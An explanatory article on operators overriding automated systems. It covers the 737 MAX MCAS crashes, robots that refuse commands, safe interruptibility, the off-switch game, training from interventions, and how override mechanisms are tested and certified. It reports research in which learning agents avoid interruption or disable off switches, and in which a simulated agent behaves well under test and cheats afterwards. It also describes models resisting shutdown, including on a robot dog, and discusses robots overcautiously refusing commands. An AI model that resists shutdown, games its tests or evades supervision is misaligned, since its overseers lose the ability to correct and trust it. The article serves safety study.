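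People on the scene can take full control, but not quickly. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). He then took nearly a minute, with the company's help, to disengage the software and drive to a nearby garage. That may be fast enough to clear a road, but it would not prevent a collision.

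### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to the 737 MAX to make the control column feel heavier in some manoeuvres, not to overrule pilots. The FAA (2020) explains that the aircraft's larger engines sit higher and farther forward than those of its predecessor. Without MCAS, this would have made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in manoeuvres such as an approach to a stall. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

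The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, no matter how far it had already moved. At 0.27° per second, the full movement took about nine seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later. If the pilot reversed only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement, the stabiliser would be 4° further nose-down after four rounds.

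On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high because of an error during an earlier repair. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings identified MCAS, which the crew's manual and training had not mentioned. The message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this one lacked. The first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed while the captain countered MCAS's trim commands.

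The crew had several ways to oppose MCAS:

| Input | Effect on the original MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pull the control column back | Opposed the nose-down movement but did not stop MCAS, and was too weak after repeated activations |
| Use the electric trim switch | Stopped and reversed the movement, but MCAS could restart five seconds after release |
| Flip the stabiliser cutout switches | Stopped MCAS, but also left only a hand-turned wheel for trimming |
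| Extend the flaps | Kept MCAS from activating |

The crew extended the flaps early in the flight, which kept MCAS off for more than two and a half minutes. Nothing in the cockpit showed them this connection, and they retracted the flaps. Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain kept trimming the nose back up before handing control to the first officer. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only ten. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force (458 N), about four times the force that the FAA has accepted as a deliberate override of an autopilot, but MCAS had no such threshold. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

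Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Their report left out both the switches and the stall warning, so the next crew could learn little from it.

The following March, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the cutout switches, after MCAS had activated twice. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, this interrupted MCAS but left them only the hand-turned wheel to adjust the trim. They had not reversed all of the nose-down trim, and investigators described the force needed to turn the wheel as "unbearable". According to FlightGlobal, they apparently restored the electric trim to get relief, which also restored MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the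 aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

The US accident investigator, the NTSB, disagrees with its Ethiopian counterpart about parts of this accident. It believes that something, most likely a bird, hit the sensor and made it fail, and says that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months earlier. If so, two unrelated faults, a bad repair and a bird strike, had the same result because MCAS relied on a single sensor, and information about MCAS was not enough to save the second aircraft.

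In its original safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. This was a reasonable reaction to the force he felt, but Boeing had counted on pilots using the trim switch, which he did not do until MCAS had run for ten seconds. Boeing had also simulated stabiliser movements of only 0.6°, the limit at high speed, and had not simulated repeated activations.

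The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°, so it would not have acted on the Lion Air fault. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. It can move the stabiliser at most 2.5° in total, even if the pilot trims in between, and a further limit ensures that pilots can still raise or lower the nose with the column alone. Boeing made the sensor-disagreement message standard, and the FAA required new training.

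The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. It did not have Boeing remove MCAS, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without MCAS or something comparable.

### Robots that refuse and explain why

The Lion Air crew never learned why their aircraft was pushing its nose down. Research on robots that refuse instructions treats an explanation as part of the refusal. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should give its user reasons she can contest and let her override some refusals.

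These systems build on five tests by Briggs and Scheutz, which check whether the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, is free to do it now, has a role that obliges it to, and can do it without breaking a rule. If the inspection robot's operator sends it into a corridor that the shift supervisor has closed, the command may fail only the last test.

Slavkovik and colleagues let the user override a robot's refusal if it protects only her. She can also override a refusal based on law or ethics if she understands which rule the robot will break and accepts liability. In their example, a passenger makes a robot taxi do an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. If the robot refuses in order to protect itself from damage or avoid inefficiency, she can override it only in an emergency. She cannot override a refusal that protects other people.

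Nobody has tested the scheme on a robot. It lets a user accept a danger to herself, yet the paper also describes a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car running a red light, and says the owner should have no choice. The rule about other people assumes that the robot identifies the danger correctly. If the robot mistakes steam for a person, the operator cannot correct it.

A robot that must guess a person's intentions is even more likely to be wrong. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care-home robot whose resident, Mohammed, asks for his bag. The robot infers that he wants a cigarette, checks this against objectives such as keeping him safe, and may refuse to fetch the bag. It then tries to mediate the conflict. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the bag contains cigarettes, 80% sure that he wants to smoke one now, and 80% sure that smoking would be unsafe.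 If these judgements are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time.

Asking a question first can help a robot avoid needless refusals. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates a robot that estimates the risk of a command and can comply, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Each clarification halves the standard deviation of the error in its estimate. If that standard deviation starts at 0.2, a robot that refuses when its estimate is above 0.5 would needlessly refuse a command with a true risk of 0.45 40% of the time. After two questions, this falls to 16%. However, a robot with a person in its path has no time to ask.

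People who rated written scenarios trusted refusals most when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a crate too heavy to lift. In the simulation, barring the robot from complying when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, which such a rule is almost guaranteed to do by design. Safety training also made the simulated robots more likely to be overcautious. The simulation calculated changes in trust using a formula fitted to the ratings, so the results do not show how people would react to a real robot that kept refusing.

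The threshold for refusal in this simulation also depends on the user's trust and mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises the threshold and so favours refusal, but if the robot refuses when the risk exceeds the threshold, a higher threshold would make it refuse less often. In either case, an operator's irritation is a poor guide to whether a corridor is safe.

### When overruling is defensible

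A designer can justify overruling the operator by making the system more likely to be right or by making its mistakes less harmful. Both are possible for the inspection robot's return to its dock.

A robot that overrules its operator only under narrow conditions will do so less often and is more likely to be right when it does. For example, if the robot has nine minutes of driving left and needs six to reach the dock, the operator can drive it directly away from the dock for another minute and a half before it has to turn back, because each minute outward also adds a minute to the return. The robot can wait until then to overrule her.

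The robot also needs a second source of information that does not share the first one's faults. It could check the battery gauge against the current it has drawn since its last charge. A second gauge of the same type would be weaker evidence, because the same cause can make both wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle. The computers used the two matching readings, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

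Limiting the robot's authority reduces the harm when both sources are wrong. The robot might turn for the dock only once per low-battery event, just as the redesigned MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises. If the operator takes back control, the robot should not turn again as soon as she releases the stick. This would prevent the endless exchange of control described earlier, although she might strand the robot.

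She can make that choice sensibly only if she gets a conflict report like the one described earlier, preferably before the robot turns. The report must include instructions for overriding the system, because a crew under pressure may not find a switch they have no reason to connect with the problem.

Switching off the system should require a deliberate action, so that an unconscious pilot slumped on the stick does not disable the system that could save her. Once a pilot switches it off, it should stay off, and she must still have controls she can use. The cutout switches did not leave the Ethiopian crew with usable controls.

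If other people bear the risk, an override need not give the operator full control. Suppose the collision stop has halted the inspection robot in front of something she can see is steam. She could hold a button to move the robot forward at 0.2 m/s, with the scanner ignored but a contact sensor on the bumper still active. With the same 0.1 s delay and brakes as before, the robot would stop within 3 cm after touching someone she had not seen.

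## Why a learning robot may come to avoid being overridden

Engineers designed Auto GCAS to overrule pilots, but a robot that learns from experience can come to avoid its operator's commands without being designed to.

Many robots use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that have earned more. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each delivery through corridor A and 0.6 for each delivery by a longer route through corridor B. On half the trips through corridor A, the operator stops the robot to let people past and sends it back to base, so it earns nothing. Corridor A then pays

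0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

points a trip on average, and the robot learns to take corridor B.

This can happen even if the robot has no concept of an operator. The stops lower the average reward for corridor A, just as a door that jammed half the time would. Taking corridor B is harmless, but the same learning process also reinforces any other behaviour that makes stops rarer. If the operator stops only one trip in ten during shift changes, the average reward for corridor A is 0.9 points at those times, and the robot may learn to wait for them.

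*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. So the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would prefer it to fetch boxes.

### Learning as if nobody had interfered

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that it does not count as part of the task. While the interruption lasts, a separate policy, such as "stop" or "back away from the edge", chooses the actions. In situation s, the robot executes action a with probability

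θ · I(s) · π_int(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s),

where π is the robot's own policy and π_int the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button, and 0 if it does not, although values in between are possible. θ is the probability that the robot then complies.

A learning policy is safely interruptible if it still converges to the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. For any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, there must be some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and this holds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments and describes the aim as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

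Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, differ in this respect. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action the robot actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

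This example assumes that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Entering corridor A gives no reward by itself. Once inside, the robot receives a reward of 1 for driving on and 0 for stopping. Q-learning assigns entry a value of 1 because driving on is the best action available inside. Sarsa assigns it 0.5 because it averages over what actually happens, including the operator's stops. Corridor B is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot enters corridor A and the Sarsa robot avoids it.

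This works only if the robot records "stop" as the action it took. Suppose it instead records its own command, "drive on", and then earns nothing because the operator has stopped the motors. Driving on will appear to earn 0.5 on average, and Q-learning will choose corridor B as well. A robot that arbitrates between several command sources should therefore learn from the command that reached the wheels.

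The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in each. If the operator always stopped the robot in some situation, the robot could never find out what driving on would earn there, so θ has to stay below 1 while the robot learns. On one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the robot ignores the button with probability 1/ln t at step t. That probability is still 7% after a million steps, which may be acceptable in simulation but hardly next to a person.

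Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use an action drawn from its own policy in its target instead of the one it executed. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be fixed as easily.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on the quantity each algorithm maximises. The usual explanation is that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. This is not quite right, because the modified Sarsa is still on-policy and ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the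 agent can move through a square containing whisky, which earns it a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the executed next action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (vary whole policies and keep what scores well) | Yes | No |

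An algorithm that ignores the supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores the changes caused by the whisky. On a real robot, the equivalent of the whisky might be a manoeuvre that damages the steering. Safe interruptibility has a drawback in the corridor example too. The Q-learning robot keeps entering corridor A, so it earns 0.5 points a trip instead of 0.6, and the operator has to stop it every other time.

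### The off-switch game

Q-learning does not lead a robot to interfere with the switch, because it ignores interruptions. A robot could also have a positive reason to accept interruptions if it treated the operator's decision as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure how. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

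Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut through a loading bay. The shortcut is worth +10 to the operator if the bay is free and −20 if a lorry is due. The robot puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, and the operator knows the timetable. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar version with one good and one bad outcome.) Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

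Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an operator who never errs, she allows the good shortcut and prevents the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, she allows the good shortcut in only 80% of cases and the bad one in 20%:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2.

Deferring is still the best choice. The result changes if the robot is certain that the shortcut is worth +10:

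| Robot's choice | Robot unsure | Robot certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an operator who never errs | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to an operator who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of a good outcome can only lose by deferring to a fallible operator, because it expects every intervention to be a mistake. With these payoffs and a 20% operator error rate, acting at once is already better than deferring when the robot's confidence in the good outcome passes 89%.

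A flat 20% error rate understates the value of deferring if people err less often when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. Under their formula, someone who wrongly blocks a +10 action 20% of the time would wrongly allow a −20 action only about 6% of the time, which raises the value of deferring from 3.2 to 4.3.

They do not think a robot should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making the robot artificially unsure isn't a good solution either, because a robot that doubts everything would keep asking questions and get little done.

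The result also depends on the operator being the robot's only source of information about what is worth doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could look up the loading timetable, it might gain by disabling the switch, checking the timetable and then deciding. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference depends on what other information is available and on how well the robot judges its own uncertainty.

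Robots and operators usually see different things, a difference the original game leaves out. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot always defers to a person who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. When each knows something the other does not, giving the person more information can even weaken the robot's incentive to defer. This complicates the case for detailed conflict reports, though operators still need them.

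*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the game assumes a robot that already aims to benefit the person, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The delivery robot earns points for deliveries whether or not they are a good idea, so it learns nothing from a stop about whether a delivery was a good idea.

### When obedience costs value, and when disobedience does

If operators make mistakes, a robot that always obeys repeats them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare such a robot with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what she values and then does whatever scores best on that estimate. They define the autonomy advantage as

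Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action ordered].

For an obedient robot, Δ is zero. No robot can do better than obey a person who always gives the best order. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is right, the best robot does at least as well as an obedient one on every order. It does better on some, which it can do only by disobeying. As it learns, it ends up following her only when her order is the best one.

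However, the robot's model is unlikely to be right. In simulations where people cared about ten features of each action, robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Suppose the delivery robot's model covers time and battery use but not noise. If an operator sends it the long way round a ward at night to keep the ward quiet, the order will look like a mistake under that model, because the route is slower and uses more charge. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than a fully obedient one.

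Milli and colleagues suggest a check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot always obeys its first ten orders and tests whether its model, based on each order alone, would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this check helped robots whose models lacked features and did not make the others perform worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

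In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a robot with an error in its goals may not obey even an order to shut down. In one of his games, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the operator, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software and values the −50 case at +54, so it takes the action whatever the operator orders. A faulty robot therefore takes the harmful action in 5% of games, which loses the operator an average of 2.5 points a game. The most the operator can gain in any game is 2 points.

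Uncertainty does not help here, because the faulty robot is uncertain only about quantities its software represents, and the sign error is not one of them. Carey therefore considers a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The operator can then order a safe action worth 1 point and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown, the faulty robot takes that route and the loss returns. Even with a stop path independent of the controller, a robot might learn to stay away from the person holding the stop button.

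### Training robots with interventions

Interventions have become a common source of training data, so how a robot learns from them matters outside these models. The older approach is to imitate the correction. In DAgger, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes as establishing the principle, an expert supplies the right action for situations that the robot has got into by following its own policy. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, and the robot learns to copy her corrective movements. BlenDAgger, described earlier, trains on corrections made while the robot shares control.

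*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises the step just before an intervention. That step gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to make interventions rare. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close. The method requires people to intervene more often when the robot is doing badly, but their corrections need not be good. On average it did two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant, with a larger advantage when the corrections were poor.

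Imitation learning gives the robot no reason to avoid the operator, because each intervention is an example to learn from and carries no penalty. Penalizing the robot for interventions can teach it to avoid the operator as well as the mistakes that need correcting.

Suppose the operator has a camera only in corridor A. She takes over on 30% of trips when the robot cuts corners and on 2% when it slows down for them. If the robot loses one point per takeover, it loses an average of 0.3 points a trip by cutting corners and 0.02 by slowing down. A robot that can change only its speed learns to slow down. If it can also choose corridor B, where she cannot see it, it can cut corners there without losing points. A robot trained by imitation might also drive badly in corridor B, because it would get no corrections there, but its training would not push it to go there.

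Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that penalizing interventions alone often fails to specify the task. They simulated a spacecraft learning to land under a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with the RLIF method, the spacecraft avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Their own method also penalizes departures from the policy the robot had before the interventions. That policy contained some information about how to land, and the spacecraft completed the task.

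Other current methods combine the penalty with a reward for the task. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the step just before an intervention gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get smaller ones because it is less certain that they helped cause it. Only the first few interventions in each attempt are penalised, which stops the penalties from outweighing the task reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger penalties made a simulated running robot behave safely sooner but get less reward from the task.

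*BEE* (2026) keeps the robot close to human corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. It succeeded on 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions on all three real-robot tasks.

Researchers often report such intervention rates as a measure of progress. For example, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of the robot's steps under human control over the last five attempts. If this share falls while success rises, that suggests the robot needs less help. A low share alone could also mean that the robot has learned to work where nobody is watching.

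### Has this happened?

In simulation, learning agents have come to avoid being overridden. Besides the off-switch results, Langlois and Everitt describe an agent that could exploit a flaw in the reward whether it did its task in simulation or in reality. A supervisor first tested the agent's policy in simulation and made it abort the real task if it cheated in the test. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the test and cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt also cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

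The choice of training signal can prevent a robot from learning to avoid being overridden. According to *Parenting* (2019), an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly learns to press a button that removes the risk of interruption. An agent trained on a supervisor's preferences between clips of its behaviour did not learn to press the button in any of 100 trials. But an agent learns nothing from these preferences about actions that the supervisor never sees.

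No one seems to have published a comparable case of a physical robot learning from interventions to avoid its operator. This is weak reassurance, because a robot arm on a bench with a person watching has few ways to escape supervision. A mobile robot that kept learning over months of work, with patchy camera coverage, would have many more.

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The trials tested how an existing model behaved, so they are not evidence that interruptions had taught the robot to resist.

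Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. In an earlier Palisade experiment, models resisted while working on arithmetic problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to ambiguous instructions, not a drive for self-preservation. A participant in a one-week BlueDot research project repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, although it was instructed to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. When the instructions made shutdown the clear priority, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

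This supports the ambiguity explanation for that model and task, though none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance on the simulated robot dog but did not eliminate it. BlueDot's result doesn't show whether the clearer wording would have eliminated it.

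## How override mechanisms are tested and what the law requires

A robot can pass its tests even if its operator will later be unable to override it. Langlois and Everitt's simulated agent learned to behave well in tests and cheat afterwards, but a system that doesn't learn can also pass its tests and fail later. On the A300 that crashed at Nagoya, pushing the controls disengaged the autopilot in most modes but not in go-around mode, so a test that left out go-around mode would have missed the problem.

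"The operator can always take back control" is too vague to test. For the inspection robot, a testable version might be:

*In every driving mode, including the return to the dock, the operator controls the wheels within 0.5 s of moving the stick past 10% of its travel, and keeps control until she gives it up. This holds under any single fault on an agreed list. Her screen shows who has control within one second.*

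For a control that measures force, the claim would give a figure in newtons instead of stick travel. The designer also has to list the exceptions. For example, PX4's stick override does not work in some failsafe states, and a collision stop may hold a robot still no matter who is steering.

### Searching every mode for an exception

In model checking, engineers build a simplified model of the robot from a few variables, such as who controls the wheels, whether the operator is holding the stick, whether the battery is low and whether the robot is heading for its dock. They add the rules for moving from one state to another and the claim they want to check. A program then explores every state the model can reach and looks for exceptions to the claim.

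Suppose the claim is that the operator keeps control for as long as she holds the stick, but one rule switches the wheels to the controller whenever the battery is low and the robot is not heading for the dock. The program finds a sequence that breaks the claim, in which the operator is steering towards the pipe joint, the battery drops below its preset level, and the controller takes over while she is still holding the stick. It prints the whole sequence so the engineers can see which rule to change. A person could check the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no variables by hand, but 20 variables have more than a million.

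The model can leave out the neural network that drives the robot and let the controller send any command at any time. If the claim still holds, it holds however the network was trained. But the model must include every way the controller can affect who has control, such as changing the mode. The model would also not cover a robot that had learned to drive out of radio range.

A successful check applies only to the model. The robot may still fail if its software has a joystick timeout that the engineers left out of the model.

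### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately break something on the real robot, or in a detailed simulation, and then try to override it.

| Fault | How testers can cause it | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Block the console's radio while the robot drives at full speed | The robot stops within the stated distance and ignores old commands when the link returns |
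| Frozen controller | Suspend the navigation program | The operator can still steer, and the stop button works |
| Stuck input | Hold the joystick signal at a fixed value | The operator has another way to take over, and the screen reports the fault |
| Two operators | Send opposite commands from two consoles | One person keeps control, and both screens show who it is |

Whether a test exposes a problem depends on the exact fault that testers introduce. In the earlier twist_mux example, testers would see nothing wrong if they interrupted the joystick's messages for 0.3 s or cut them off permanently. Only a gap slightly longer than the half-second timeout would reveal the brief, unintended handover. Similarly, a program whose planning has frozen while its heartbeat continues is harder to detect than one that is suspended entirely, because full suspension also stops the heartbeat.

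Testers can inject only the faults they think of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty faults make 190 pairs, and testing each pair in every mode of a four-mode robot takes 760 tests.

Other tests check the hardware. Testers can measure the force needed to operate the control, time the response from the moment of the push, and measure stopping distances with the heaviest load on the steepest permitted slope. They can also cut each wire of the stop circuit in turn, or bridge a relay's contacts to simulate a relay stuck closed. The worst result matters more than the average because the override is claimed to work every time it is used.

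### How aviation tests an override

Chapter 9 of the FAA's circular on autopilots, as issued in 2014, combines several of these methods. (The circular is still active, now as *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.)

To test an autopilot that should disengage when a pilot overrides it, the pilot pushes the controls in each axis where this should happen. She then repeats the test, building up the force faster each time. The testers assess what the aircraft does when she starts pushing and when she lets go. Some autopilots take more force to override when several channels are engaged, so the testers also try the override in that condition.

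To test the override of autothrust, the system that controls engine power, the pilot moves the thrust levers with one hand while flying with the other. This shows whether the pilot can override the system without letting go of the control wheel. If the override switches autothrust off, the testers check that the alerts make this clear to the crew.

The trim test addresses the problem at Nagoya. The pilot pushes too gently to disengage the autopilot, and the testers check that automatic trim does not create a hazard. If the autopilot stays engaged however hard she pushes, she keeps overriding it for "an extended period of time" and then presses the disconnect button. The testers assess the resulting jolt and whether any alerts came in time. The circular does not specify how long that period is, but on the A300 the stabiliser came close to its limit in about 18 seconds.

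The chapter also covers autopilot failures, which testers introduce at the most critical combination of conditions such as weight, speed and altitude. If the failure moves the controls suddenly, they normally allow the pilot at least one second to recognise it, and movement of the control wheel alone does not count as a sign of the failure. The pilot then waits another three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach, before starting to recover. Slow failures, such as a gradual sideways drift in cruise, can take much longer to recognise.

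The results can limit where pilots use the autopilot. On approaches without vertical guidance, an autopilot that lacks protection against its own failures typically has to be off below 50 feet or twice the height the aircraft loses in a failure, whichever is higher. A robot maker could double the measured error in the same way. If a steering fault carries the inspection robot 0.4 m sideways before a tester who waits four seconds can correct it, the robot should drive itself only where it has at least 0.8 m of clearance.

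When a test pilot waits three seconds and then recovers, the test shows that the aircraft is recoverable after that delay, but not that an airline pilot would respond that quickly. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds, but the Lion Air captain first used the trim switch after ten. The binding rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, assumes only that the pilot acts "within a reasonable period of time". GAMA (2023), the trade association for makers of general aviation aircraft, included pilot response time, assumptions about crews and the choice of representative pilots among 12 topics for improving certification after the 737 MAX accidents.

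The disconnect button can also fail, and the FAA expects the manufacturer to show by analysis that this is acceptably unlikely. A manufacturer that claims pilots could land with the autopilot still engaged has to demonstrate it in flight. Failures expected to occur less than once in ten million flight hours need no flight test.

### Performance levels for stop circuits

Makers of industrial robots analyze stop circuits in a similar way. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these parts by their average rate of dangerous failures. For a stop circuit, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the robot running when someone pressed the stop button.

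| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Most failures a year in 1,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 |

The designer chooses the level by asking how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A robot that could crush someone with little chance of escape would need level d if people were seldom near it and level e if they were often near it. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop.

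A simple circuit with one relay can normally reach only level c on this scale. Even if it fails dangerously just once in 100 years (876,000 hours) on average, the longest time the standard normally credits, its rate of dangerous failure is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach level d, designers usually put two relays in series, so that either can cut the power, and add a circuit that prevents a restart if one has stuck. They also have to guard against a single cause, such as an overheated cabinet, making both relays stick.

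A fault in a stop circuit can stay hidden for a long time, because the robot drives normally until someone needs to stop it. Testing the one-relay circuit once a year, after 4,000 hours of use, leaves a fault undetected for 2,000 hours on average. The chance that the button will not work at any given moment then averages about 0.2%. Weekly testing reduces it to about 0.004%.

The performance level covers only the control circuit, so a robot whose stop is rated level e may still fall on someone when it loses power.

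### What 300 successes show

Suppose testers override the inspection robot 300 times and it works every time. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If an override works in all 300 test attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 1% of uses. A single failure in those 300 attempts would raise that limit to about 1.6%. An operator who overrides the robot ten times a day makes 2,500 attempts in 250 working days, so even with a 1% limit, the override could fail 25 times a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

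The attempts are also rarely independent. If the testers make all 300 attempts on one robot in manual mode, they learn nothing about the return to the dock. If they spread the attempts evenly over 30 combinations of mode and fault, each gets ten, and ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Nobody can verify the higher performance levels by counting successes on one machine. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this would take about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 125 days with 1,000 robots running around the clock. Designers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from data on each component and how the components connect.

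Successful tests alone cannot prove that an override always works, because the next attempt may come in an untested situation. The claim also needs an argument based on how the robot is built. If all motor power flows through a relay that the autonomous controller cannot close, no command from the controller can keep the motors running after the relay opens. This holds even in untested modes and with future software.

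The argument in turn depends on the robot matching its wiring diagram. A technician might bridge the relay during a repair and forget to remove the wire, but one press of the stop button would reveal the mistake. The argument is harder to make for an override that lets the operator steer, because her commands have to pass through software. The designer can make it easier by using a small, separate program to choose between commands, and keeping that program simple enough to check completely.

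### Operators who do not expect the test

An operator who has practised 20 overrides that morning will have her hand near the stick when the next fault occurs. If she responds in 1 s and a surprised operator needs 6 s, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 m farther before the surprised operator acts.

Each person can be properly surprised only once, so the sample size is the number of people, no matter how many faults each one faces. To have 95% confidence that no more than 10% of operators would fail, testers need 29 people, and all of them must succeed the first time. For a limit of 1%, they need 299. In the ISAE experiment, only four of 13 people succeeded, although all had practised the same fault.

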